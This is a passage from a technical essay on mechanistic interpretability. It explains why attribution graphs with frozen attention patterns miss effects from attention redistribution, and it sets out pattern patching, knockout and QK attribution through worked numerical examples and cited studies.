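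Removing the feature at R lowers R's score from 5 to 1. T's weight returns to 0.665, and the head adds 1.33 logits. No value has changed, so the value part is zero and the whole increase of 1.10 comes from the pattern part, but the graph predicts no change.

In practice, the graph may omit T entirely. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs to the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which may remove a source with a small edge.

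Now suppose the same feature also changes R's value, so that R would contribute −0.5 if it received all the attention. R then has an edge of $0.844 \times (-0.5) = -0.42$, and the head's total contribution is −0.19. Removing the feature raises that total by 1.52, to 1.33. The graph accounts for 0.42 of this increase but still omits the 1.10 lost from T. If the value part were computed with the second run's attention weights, it would be 0.045 and the remainder 1.479, because almost all of R's direct effect depends on the attention it gained.

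If R wrote +0.5 instead, the graph would show the wrong sign for the effect of the feature at R. Removing the feature would raise the right answer's logit by 0.68, because the attention that R takes from T lowers the logit by more than R's contribution raises it. But R's edge in the graph is +0.42, which makes the feature seem to support the right answer.

| | R writes nothing | R writes −0.5 | R writes +0.5 |
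|---|---|---|---|
| Edge from T | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Edge from R | none | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| Head's contribution | 0.23 | −0.19 | 0.65 |
| Effect of removing R's feature, according to the graph | 0 | +0.42 | −0.42 |
| Actual effect of removing it | +1.10 | +1.52 | +0.68 |

The second column may be the most misleading in practice. Its negative edge explains only 28% of the effect, but it is a real cause with the right sign, so an analyst trying to explain a low logit has little reason to keep looking after finding it.

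Experiments on the real model can expose the omission only if they let the attention weights change. In their perturbation experiments, Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed at their values from the unperturbed run. They point out that the direct effect of one feature on the next is then nearly certain to match the graph, so the experiments mainly test longer chains of effects. In the first column of the table, removing R's feature with the patterns fixed would change nothing, which matches the graph exactly. The agreement they report between graphs and experiments therefore doesn't show how often attention redistribution matters.

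Frozen-pattern attribution can detect suppression on the OV side. Ge and colleagues studied a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. One attention head carries a positive contribution to this feature from an opening bracket and a negative one from a closing bracket. In a text with nested brackets, just after the inner pair had closed, the opening-bracket feature's contribution was 314% of the in-bracket feature's activation. Other contributions must therefore have subtracted more than twice that activation, and most of this suppression came from the closing bracket. The head attended to both kinds of bracket whatever the current token was, so the suppression appeared in the graph as a negative term from the closing bracket.

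### Two prompts where the graph explains little

Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where fixed attention patterns made their graphs "essentially useless". They describe two of these cases in detail, both from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first is the longer "Aunt Sally" prompt: *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*. The model continues with "Sally". The graph shows direct edges from "Sally" features at the earlier *Sally* to features that promote the word "Sally", and to the word's logit. This shows that the model predicted "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. The heads read from that token because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt", but the graph leaves this out. A feature at *Sally* that represents "the last word was Aunt" affects the answer by strengthening the key there, and the graph has no edge for this effect.

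Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could see this as a step backward. Researchers had already explained the same behaviour in much smaller, two-layer models without MLPs by studying induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

In their second example, the model has to answer a multiple-choice question:

*In what year did World War II end? (A) 1776 (B) 1945 (C) 1865*

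The model answers "B". The graph traces this mostly to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", with a direct path from the token "B" as well. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues investigated by hand and found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the model's answer. They could only guess how the features guided attention, and they listed other explanations they hadn't ruled out.

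In the multiple-choice question, the answer depends on the final position attending more to option B than to options A and C. If A and C receive little attention, their edges are small. This could result from a mechanism that identifies 1945 as right and raises B's score, or from one that identifies 1776 and 1865 as wrong and lowers the scores of A and C. Both could produce the same attention weights, and therefore the same edges, so small edges alone don't show which mechanism was involved.

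Kamath and colleagues, from the same group, later noted that the graph also doesn't show which heads carried the information, because each edge is a sum over heads. Separating the paths afterwards is hard, since their number grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. When the group re-examined both prompts with a method for explaining attention scores, they found that features for the names of aunts and uncles helped attract attention to *Sally*, and "correct answer" features helped attract it to option B.

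A graph that seems informative can still have this kind of gap. In the graph for the *National Digital Analytics Group* prompt, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect is on the attention patterns. This possibility is a reason not to treat a near-zero edge as evidence that a word played no part.

### Where a frozen pattern is enough

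None of the edges in these graphs is false. The model did copy from *Sally* on the first prompt and read from option B on the second. Ameisen and colleagues defend their case studies by arguing that attention wasn't the "crux" of the computation in the examples they chose.

Their analysis of the sum 36 + 59 is one such case. Attention heads bring information about both numbers to the equals sign, where features combine it along separate paths, some for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers inhibited the features for the final digit of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit was wrong, as expected if the paths are separate. A model has to read both numbers whatever they are, so the interesting part of this computation probably happens after the heads have moved the information.

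Experiments that replace attention weights and values separately also provide evidence. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions together with a retrieved text that partly contradicted them. In one example, the instructions call for vegan cooking and the text is a tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. For each task, they also prepared a text that agreed with the instructions. They measured how strongly the model preferred valid answers to invalid ones at a point soon after it began to answer. Then they reran the conflicting case with parts of the attention computation taken from the run with the agreeing text.

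Replacing both the attention weights and the values shifted the preference towards valid answers. Across four open-weight models, replacing only the values produced 65–83% of that shift, while replacing only the weights produced 8.5–15%. When the replacement covered only what came from the retrieved text, replacing the weights alone produced 18–26%. So a method that ignored changes in the weights would still have captured most of the effect. This may not hold for other comparisons, because the two runs had different retrieved texts, and different words produce different values.

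Attention at earlier heads may still have mattered when the value part at a later head is large, because the values at a late layer depend on what earlier heads have moved to each position. Jiang and colleagues found directions in the value contributions that distinguished conflicting from supportive runs, then removed them. Removing directions estimated from tokens outside the retrieved text restored the preference for valid answers several times as strongly as removing directions estimated from the text itself. The rest of the prompt was the same in both runs, so earlier heads must have carried the difference to those tokens. The experiment doesn't show whether those heads copied different information or attended to different places.

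The balance can also differ between heads in a single task. Zou and colleagues found one group of heads that influenced whether a model reported an altered position. For these heads, removing the value part reduced accuracy more than removing the pattern part, although the comparison favored the value part because it included the interaction. In a later layer, one or two heads helped determine which position the model named. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different candidate, the model named that candidate more often than any other answer, on average across their test settings. The effect was weaker in Gemma than in the other two models. Freezing the pattern would lose relatively little for the first group, but for the later heads it would not explain why the model named one position rather than another.

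### Unattended sources and inactive features

Attribution graphs have a second gap that is easy to confuse with this one. They include only features active on the prompt, but sometimes a feature matters because it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph omits them by default. To identify them, the researchers paired prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focused on features active on at least one prompt in each pair.

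The features at an unattended source are active and can appear in the graph, but their edges are small because the head gives the source little weight. The graph omits the effect of other sources on that weight. Adding nodes doesn't help, because a graph with frozen attention patterns has no edge that could represent that effect. An inactive feature, by contrast, has no node in the graph. If other features suppress it by writing negative contributions, those contributions are linear, so the graph can show them once an analyst adds the missing feature by hand.

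The two problems can also occur together. Suppose a feature at the destination gets all its input from the head in the worked example and needs an input of at least 1 to become active. The strong match at R reduces its input from 1.33 to 0.23, so the feature is inactive and missing from the graph. Even if an analyst adds it back, the graph will show an input of 0.23 from T and nothing from R.

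## Testing whether an effect passes through the attention pattern

The feature at R lowers the right answer's logit by 1.10, but an attribution graph does not attribute any of this reduction to the feature. An experimenter can measure the reduction by comparing runs in which the attention patterns can change with runs in which they are frozen.

### Free and frozen runs

The comparison needs two prompts that differ only in the suspected rival. In the running example, one prompt has a word at R that matches the query strongly, and the control prompt has a word there that doesn't. We measure the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda favours this measure because it equals the difference between the two log probabilities and is close to linear in the final residual stream. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. To keep the arithmetic simple,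 we can choose a wrong answer whose logit the head adds nothing to.

The test takes three runs:

1. Run the prompt with the strong match and record every head's attention weights. The head adds 0.23 to the right answer.
2. Run the control prompt normally. The head adds 1.33, so the rival's effect with free patterns is 1.10 logits.
3. Run the control prompt again, but make every head use the weights recorded in the first run. The values still come from the control prompt. The head adds 0.23, so the effect with frozen patterns is zero.

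The gap between the free and frozen effects, here the full 1.10, is the part that runs through attention.

The word at R often also has a different value in the two prompts. If R would contribute −0.5 in the first prompt and nothing in the control, the free effect is 1.52. The gap is 1.10 with weights frozen from the first prompt and 1.48 with weights frozen from the control. The gaps differ because only the second includes the interaction between weight and value, so it is best to run the test both ways and report both gaps.

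A single pair of prompts can also mislead. On a prompt where GPT-2 Small had to choose between "Mary" and "John", Nanda found that a fixed bias raised "John" by about 1 logit relative to "Mary", when the whole difference he wanted to explain was 3 logits. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names exchanged removes this kind of bias.

### Pattern patching

The three runs treat all heads together. Pattern patching tests particular heads by replacing their attention weights with those from another run while leaving their values unchanged.

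The experimenter first chooses which heads to test. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until it reads a persuasive passage in favour of a wrong option. For each question, they made a control prompt by replacing the passage with a neutral sentence. They then ran the model on the persuasive prompt, replacing the output of one head or MLP at a time with its output on the control prompt. Most replacements hardly changed the probability of the correct option, but in each of four models, one or a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the recovery in that probability. In Llama-3 8B, the strongest was a head in layer 17.

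The positions must also line up so that each copied weight goes to the right token. The simplest way is to write two prompts with the same number of tokens and the same words in the same places. Alternatively, one can run the same prompt twice, alter the model's internal state in one run, and copy the resulting row into the unaltered run. Sun and colleagues did this in a later experiment, in which 2,362 of the 3,548 control prompts differed in length from the originals.

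The experimenter then copies the whole row of weights at the destination, uses them to average the head's current values, and measures the logit difference. In the running example, copying the control prompt's row into the prompt with the strong match returns T's weight to 0.665. The head again adds 1.33 to the right answer, so the patch recovers the full 1.10. If R would contribute −0.5, the patch recovers 1.48. That figure matches the larger of the two gaps above because both calculations use the values from the prompt with the strong match.

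When Sun and colleagues patched only the layer-17 head's attention row, the probability of the correct option rose by 42.10 percentage points on average. Replacing the head's whole output raised it by 47.28 points, so the weights alone produced 89% of the recovery. Shares of a probability are less exact than shares of a logit difference, because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely responds to further changes in the logits. The result shows that persuasion worked mostly by redirecting this head's attention. Like any result about weights alone, it doesn't show whether the wrong option's score rose or the correct option's score fell.

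Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the pattern is necessary, but almost any disturbance can make a model fail, so a wrong answer after a patch is weak evidence by itself. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) combined both directions with several controls. It steered the internal state of looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times, to change the result. On a task that required eight steps through a graph, a looped language model called Ouro answered 251 of 256 questions correctly with steering and none without it. Inserting attention patterns from the steered run into the unsteered run was enough to produce 248 correct answers. When patterns from the unsteered run were inserted into the steered run, it got no answers right.

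The score of 248 is convincing because the controls all scored zero. In these, the researchers copied only values, used patterns from an unrelated graph or the wrong loop, or patched a comparison set of heads. In a smaller looped model, the same procedure had a less complete effect, raising accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, and the effect varied between separately trained copies of the model. In one copy, patching a single head raised accuracy from 68.3% to 89.4%, close to the 93.8% from patching all four heads.

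### Rows, single weights, scores and knockout

There are other ways to undo a rival's effect on a head, and they don't all give the same answer. The table shows their results on the prompt with the strong match, first when R writes nothing and then when R would contribute −0.5. The copied weights and scores come from the control prompt.

| Change to the head | Weights of T, R, B | Sum | Contribution if R writes nothing | Contribution if R writes −0.5 |
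|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114, 0.844, 0.042 | 1 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Copy the whole row | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| Copy T's weight only | 0.665, 0.844, 0.042 | 1.55 | 1.33 | 0.91 |
| Copy R's weight only | 0.114, 0.090, 0.042 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Copy R's score only | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| Set R's score to minus infinity | 0.731, 0, 0.269 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
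| Copy the row with T and R exchanged | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 | 1 | 0.18 | −0.15 |

Copying a single weight produces a row that softmax could never produce, because the weights no longer sum to one. This is easy to check. The worst case is copying R's weight alone. This removes attention from R without returning it to T, so the right answer gains nothing, and an experimenter could conclude that attention to R was harmless. Copying T's weight alone gives the correct 1.33 when R writes nothing, but too small a value when R writes something.

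Copying R's score avoids the problem, because softmax then recalculates the whole row, and it can also show which score changed. Copying T's score has no effect in the example, because it is 3 in both runs. But the overall level of the scores is arbitrary, so mixing scores from two runs can give misleading results. Suppose the strong match came from a changed query, which gave T, R and B scores of 1, 3 and 0. Replacing R's 3 with the control prompt's 1 leaves T with a weight of 0.422 and recovers only 0.62 of the 1.10 logits, while copying the whole row still recovers all 1.10. When a patch to one score recovers less than a patch to the row, at least one other score must have changed.

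Attention knockout means setting a score to minus infinity or, in practice, to a very large negative number. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) used −10⁹ to stop the positions that generate an answer's digits from attending to one input token. The researchers blocked this connection in more and more layers, starting from the first layer in one series and from the last in another, to find out in which layers the model needed it.

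Knockout needs no second prompt, but it removes more than the rival's extra match. In the example, it also removes the 0.090 weight that R had in the control prompt, so T's weight rises to 0.731, above its original 0.665. The patch recovers 1.23 logits, or 112% of the effect. In general, T ends up with its control weight divided by $1 - A_R$, where $A_R$ is R's weight in the control prompt. If $A_R$ were 0.5, T's weight would be twice its control value.

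The error shows up when we run the same knockout on the control prompt, where the head's contribution rises from 1.33 to 1.46 even though the strong match is absent. Subtracting this increase of 0.13 from 1.23 gives the correct 1.10. Knockout also deletes whatever R writes, so if R would contribute −0.5, knockout raises the head's contribution by 1.66, which is more than the total difference of 1.52 between the two prompts.

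Removing the whole head is an even coarser intervention. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares zeroing the outputs of selected induction heads with blocking only these heads' attention to the tokens that induction would pick out. Zeroing a head would also remove anything useful it does when it attends elsewhere.

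The last row of the table shows an alignment mistake, which a single extra token in one prompt can cause. The weights still sum to one, so checking their sum doesn't catch it. But "restoring" the pattern makes the answer slightly worse, 0.18 instead of 0.23, which suggests something is wrong. Listing the tokens next to their new weights reveals the cause.

### Which other heads to freeze

Patching a head changes the input to every later head. If the later heads run normally, the measured effect includes their responses, some of which may compensate for the change. Freezing their attention patterns leaves only the part of the effect that reaches the output without changing where they attend. Any difference between the two results comes from changes in the later heads' attention patterns.

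Freezing too many attention patterns can hide the effect. Suppose an earlier head writes the matching feature to R's position. Removing that head's output should restore T's weight and recover 1.10 logits. But if all later patterns are frozen, removing it recovers nothing, because the weights that would have changed are frozen too.

Freezing a head's output also differs from freezing its pattern. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) isolated the direct influence of one head on another by fixing the outputs of all the other heads, so that changes in their attention weights or values had no effect. In the version of the example where R would contribute −0.5, freezing the head's output removes the whole effect of 1.52, while freezing its pattern removes only the 1.10 that passes through the pattern.

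Sun and colleagues used two tests to trace persuasion through particular heads. They prepared versions of the persuasive passages that left out the name of the wrong answer. For example, a passage about Christopher Columbus began with "a person" instead of his name. They then copied the attention output of one early layer between the two versions, only at the tokens of the answer options. In several middle layers, this was enough to change the model's answers.

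To test whether the change ran through the heads they had identified, they saved those heads' attention rows from the altered run and replayed them in an untouched run of the same prompt. They then repeated the alteration while holding the rows at their untouched values. They replaced rows only at the final token and left all other heads free. Replaying the rows reproduced much of the effect, and freezing them removed much of it. A second group of heads accounted for less of the effect by itself, but adding it to the first group usually increased the share explained.

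The two tests can give different shares. With an R that would contribute −0.5, replaying the control row recovers 1.48 of the 1.52 logits, or 97%, but freezing the pattern removes only 72%. The difference is again the interaction between weight and value.

### Earlier uses of frozen patterns

Researchers first froze attention patterns to exclude changes in them from their measurements. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used pattern-preserving ablation on small transformers without MLPs. This method runs the model once to save the attention patterns, then again without one head's output while the other heads use the saved patterns, so it measures only what the removed head contributes through values. This is the frozen half of the comparison. The other half is an ordinary ablation, which lets the patterns change.

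Freezing a pattern blocks a head's query and key routes together, but path patching can test them separately. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) treats the query, key and value inputs of a head as separate routes. An experimenter can give one route the activations from a different text and leave the others unchanged. In the running example, blocking only the key route would remove the effect of a stronger match at R, while blocking only the query route would not.

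They tested a simple account of two induction heads in a two-layer model, in which the query depends only on the current token, the value only on the token the head reads, and the key only on an earlier head that attends to the preceding token. They scored each claim from 0% (no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter) to 100% (the same prediction error as the full model on every example). The claims scored 49%, 64% and 53% separately, but only 28% together. The score rose to 74% after they let the heads use several recent tokens and let one of them attend to words that tend to recur, so even in this well-known mechanism, attention depended on more than the simple account allowed.

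### Whole states and learned directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared free and frozen patterns on a much larger scale. They wanted to explain why, in activation patching, copying a learned part of a model's internal state from one prompt to another often changes the answer more than copying the whole state does. The learned part in their experiments is usually a single direction, found by distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains the direction so that copying only the state's component along it makes the model give the other prompt's answer.

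They tested 78 tasks in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of prompts, they patched one part of the sentence at a time in every second layer, using either the whole state or only the component along the learned direction. They measured the effect on the logit difference between the two prompts' answers twice, once letting the attention weights change and once fixing them in every later head to their values from the unpatched run. This gave results for 18,221 sites, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer, for one task in one model.

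| Effect, summed over sites | Share that freezing attention removes |
|---|---|
| Copying the whole state | 10% |
| Copying along the learned direction | 39% |
| The learned direction's excess over the whole state | 58% |
| The learned direction at off-route sites | 75% |

Whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect with attention frozen. The off-route sites are 4,300 places where the learned direction changed the answer but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched a second part of the sentence. Most effects at these sites were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the whole prompt.

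One of their examples is a film review that ends "This movie is", and Qwen2.5-0.5B has to predict a positive or negative word next. Copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of switching prompts. Copying only along the learned direction produced 86%, but only 9% remained when attention was frozen. Copying along this direction had made the final word attend much more to the verb. In the training run they examined closely, attention to the verb rose only when the copied state came from a negative review. In the other half of the pairs, the same direction lowered attention to the verb and hardly changed the answer.

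To see why the two patches differ, write $a$ for the direction in the state that raises a head's score most steeply, with its length giving the slope, and $\Delta$ for the difference between the two states. For small changes, copying the whole state and copying along a unit direction $d$ change the score by

$$a^\top \Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad (a^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

The second expression is largest when $d$ lies halfway between $a$ and $\Delta$, where it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(a^\top\Delta + \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert)$. This maximum can be large even when $a^\top \Delta$ is zero, so a learned direction can attract attention through a difference that the head normally ignores.

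In the running example, the query is (1, 0) and R's key in the control prompt is (1, 3), which gives a score of 1. If the key is just the state at R, and another prompt has the state (1, 11) there, the difference is (0, 8). Copying the whole state leaves the score at 1, because the score depends only on the key's first entry. But copying only the component of (0, 8) along the direction halfway between the query and the difference, which is (4, 4), changes the key to (5, 7) and raises the score to 5. T's weight falls to 0.114, and the right answer loses 1.10 logits through the change in the attention pattern alone. The rest of the difference, (−4, 4), would have lowered the score by 4, which is why copying the whole state has no effect.

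DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger changes in the answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state at the same site, its effect was close to that target. Their formula described the changes in attention well in the first block that read the patched state. But at many sites the largest rise in attention came in a later block, as it did for "cherished". The formula also predicted which effects ran through attention no better than simple measures such as the size of the change in the state. It explains how a learned direction can redirect attention, but it may not fully explain what happens at every site.

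The 0.90 for whole states isn't evidence that attention redistribution is rare, because it is a sum over many sites and can hide individual sites where freezing removes most of the effect. In many of the tasks, the prompts also differ in a word whose content the answer depends on, such as a singular or plural subject, which favours effects through values. Sun and colleagues found the reverse in their persuasion experiment, where a decisive head mostly copied whichever option it attended to. Even for learned directions, the share varied by task. Across models, freezing removed 16–26% of the typical effect on subject–verb agreement, but 57–72% on constructions such as "no … ever", where a later word needs an earlier one to permit it.

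An experimenter who suspects a rival should therefore test the behaviour in question using whole states from a real prompt, because a learned direction may redirect attention in ways the model wouldn't on those prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of any learned direction next to the whole-state effect at the same site, and repeating the measurement with attention frozen. This takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts at each site.

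## Explaining an attention score by pairs of query and key features

Pattern patching can show that an effect passes through a head's attention weights, but not which features produced those weights. Each score is bilinear in the residual streams at the destination and the source, so if we can write both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features. Kamath and colleagues introduced this method, which they call QK attribution, in July 2025 to explain the attention patterns that attribution graphs had treated as constants.

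### Multiplying out the score

The method needs a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at each layer. The autoencoder describes the stream at a position as a sum of active features, a bias vector $b$ that is the same at every position, and an error $e$, which is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Write $a_i$ for a feature's activation and $u_i$ for its direction. Then

$$x_d = \sum_i a_i u_i + b + e_d, \qquad x_s = \sum_j a_j u_j + b + e_s,$$

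where $i$ runs over the features active at the destination and $j$ over those active at the source. Substituting both sums into $S_{ds} = x_d^\top W_{QK}\, x_s$ and multiplying out gives

$$S_{ds} = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + \sum_i a_i\, u_i^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_j a_j\, b^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + b^\top W_{QK}\, b + \text{terms with an error}.$$

Each term is the product of one query-side part and one key-side part. The terms add up exactly to the score because the sum includes the errors. The analyst ranks the terms by size and reads the labels of the features in the largest ones.

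The factor $u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j$ depends only on the model's weights and measures how strongly this head matches the two features. If it is 0.5 and the features have activations of 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing. A feature at a source therefore attracts attention only in combination with something at the destination, which may be another feature or just the bias.

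With 100 active features at each position, plus a bias and an error on each side, a single score has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms. One way to shorten this list is to add up all the terms that share a feature, which gives that feature's marginal contribution. Luger and colleagues' HeadVis tool computes these attributions on demand for any two tokens, using a dictionary of 10 million features. But a marginal can hide effects that cancel. For example, a feature with one product of +3 and another of −3 has a marginal of zero.

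Terms that include the key-side bias can't affect the attention weights. This bias is the same vector at every source, so each of these terms adds the same amount to every score at the destination, which doesn't change the softmax output. A product of the query-side bias with a key feature does differ between sources, and it attracts the head's attention to that feature whatever is active at the destination.

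### Normalisation and position

Normalisation changes the features before they enter the score, so Kamath and colleagues first pass each feature vector through a linear version of the normalisation step and add any bias from that step to the bias term. If the linear version uses the denominator recorded in the run, as attribution graphs do, the products still add up to the actual score. But removing a feature would also change the denominator, and with it every other product on that side, so the change in the score may differ somewhat from the listed product.

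Liu and Deng worked from the weights alone, without a prompt, so they had no recorded denominators and normalised each feature's direction by itself. This is an approximation, since a real denominator depends on everything else in the stream at that position.

Rotary position embeddings need a different adjustment. They rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, and in the dot product only the distance between the two positions matters. The factor for a pair of features becomes

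$$u_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{s-d}\, W_K\, u_j,$$

where $R_{s-d}$ is the rotation for that distance. Two features can therefore match strongly when they are close together and weakly when they are far apart. A product with the key-side bias also varies with distance, so it no longer cancels.

Kamath and colleagues left positional effects out of their analysis of "Aunt Sally", although they expected these effects to matter. In a text with several titles and names, each name should attend to the nearest title, and the content of the features alone may not explain how it does so.

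### Which head carried an edge

An analyst also has to decide which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues do this by measuring how much each head contributes to an edge in an attribution graph. The nodes in these graphs are features from the residual-stream autoencoders, and each edge joins features in adjacent layers. An edge has one component that passes through attention, one that passes through the MLP, and one that passes straight along the residual stream. For a feature $f$ at the source and a feature $g$ at the destination, the attention component is

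$$\sum_h a_f\, a_g \left(u_g^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, u_f\right) A_{ds}^{h}.$$

The term for head $h$ is that head's loading on the edge. It combines how well the head's OV side converts $f$ into $g$ with how much the head attends to the source. If both activations are 1, the loading is the OV factor times the attention weight, so a head with an OV factor of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 0.4, while a head with an OV factor of 2 and a weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.2. For the heads with the largest loadings, the analyst examines the QK attributions for the two positions the edge connects.

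This works only if each edge passes through at most one attention layer. In the transcoder graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge can span many layers, and at each layer the information may pass through any head or bypass them all. With five layers of 12 heads each, there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible paths. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer.

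Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. The first adds features from autoencoders trained on the output of each attention layer. The second replaces the attention layer with multi-token transcoders, whose features read at one position and write at another. Jermyn and colleagues had developed these transcoders earlier, giving each feature a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Both methods accumulate errors across layers, and error nodes came to dominate the graphs. Kamath and colleagues therefore chose the third option, autoencoders on the residual stream.

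With that choice, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear. Unlike a transcoder, a residual-stream autoencoder leaves the MLP in place, so the MLP's effect has to be estimated with a gradient. This estimate may hold only very close to the prompt in question, or be hard to interpret. Several heads in the same layer can still share an edge.

Such sharing can be extensive. According to Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, dozens of attention components can affect a single edge in an ordinary model. To reduce this, they retrain the model to use fewer connections. They add a gate to every pair of positions in every head and penalise open gates as long as the model's prediction error stays near a target. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 0.44%. Prediction error rose slightly,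 from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo. The circuits behind particular tasks then needed up to four times fewer heads.

This makes it easier to identify the head behind an edge, but the result describes the retrained model. A source can also still be a rival even when its gate is closed, because the gates act after softmax and its score still counts in the denominator.

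### What the products showed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues traced the edges from the first *Sally* to the features at the final *Aunt* that promote the word "Sally". A small set of heads carried these edges, and two rules seemed to determine where the heads attended, one matching names in general and the other matching names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

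A different match explains how *Sally* came to carry information about the word before it. In the heads that moved this information, "first name" features at *Sally* matched features at *Aunt* that are active on titles before a name, such as "Mr.". Attention to the previous token therefore depended partly on what the two tokens meant, not only on their positions.

The rules are easier to tell apart with a longer name. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes *I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary* with "Sue". "Mary" features in the query matched "token after Mary" features in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" features matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. The head added the results of two separate tests, so no single pair of directions could reproduce its score. Kamath and colleagues call even this account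 a dramatic oversimplification, because they saw several other kinds of match, including one between the query-side bias and general name features.

For the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the products explain much of what the attribution graph did not. The heads that copied "B" to the final position matched "correct answer" features in the keys with the query-side bias and with a group of query features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Because of the bias, these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and the query features strengthened that tendency. Option B therefore gained attention at least partly because its own score rose. The researchers' diagram of the mechanism also includes features for incorrect answers, so lower scores at A and C may have contributed.

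The analysis went only one step back. The "correct answer" features seemed to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the event itself, but error nodes hid most of the input from other tokens.

A list of products explains an attention score on one prompt, which may show only a small part of what the head does. Luger and colleagues examined the same answer-selecting head on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples where it was most active. It was active in text such as dialogues and sentiment classification, with entirely different features each time. They loosely describe the common pattern as a match between content marked as relevant and a position where the model is about to produce such content. In support of this, the head's key matrix maps the "correct answer" feature close to other features for relevant content, although they are almost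 orthogonal to it in the residual stream.

Even a simple head can have limits that don't show up in the products. Another head in the same model links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its products pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits, which suggests that the head links the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tested each of these years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

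### Products with a negative sign

Kamath and colleagues found that negative products played a clear role when they asked the model to answer yes or no to *The color of a banana is yellow?* The model answers "Yes", but changing "yellow" to "red" makes it answer "No". They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

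In both versions, features at the colour word received strong input from features at "banana". The input features were fairly similar, but the heads that carried them were different. One set, the concordance heads, carried the input when the colour was right and led to a feature for plausible properties. The other set, the discordance heads, carried it when the colour was wrong and led to a feature for discordant statements. The products explain the switch:

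| Pair of features | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" in the query, "banana" in the key | Positive | Negative |
| "Red" in the query, "banana" in the key | Negative | Positive |

The same heads seem to check sums. For *18+5=23?*, features at "23" for numbers spaced five apart interacted with features at "5" to raise the attention score in the concordance heads and lower it in the discordance heads. Replacing "5" with "6" reversed both effects. Here too, Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model had computed the sum before checking it.

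They also found the difference between the two kinds of head without using features. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which show whether a head tends to favour or penalise similar inputs, were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. This supports the feature-based result because it doesn't depend on how the autoencoder divided the stream into features.

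A negative product lowers the score of its source. If a discordance head attends little from "yellow" to "banana", the negative product in the score for "banana" is at least part of the reason, and an analyst who decomposes that score will find it.

### When the cause is at another source

We can decompose the scores in the example with T, R and B by assuming that the query (1, 0) comes from a single feature F at the destination. Each key is the sum of a bias (1, 0) and a feature at that position, which contributes (2, 1) at T, (0, 3) at R and (1, 0) at B. This gives the original keys (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 0). The strong match at R comes from an extra feature G, which adds (4, 0) to R's key. The last column shows what happens if the keys stay as they were but a different feature, F′, replaces F and changes the query to (0, 1).

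| Source and key-side part | Original run | G is active at R | F′ replaces F |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: bias | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| T: own feature | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| R: bias | +1 | +1 | 0 |
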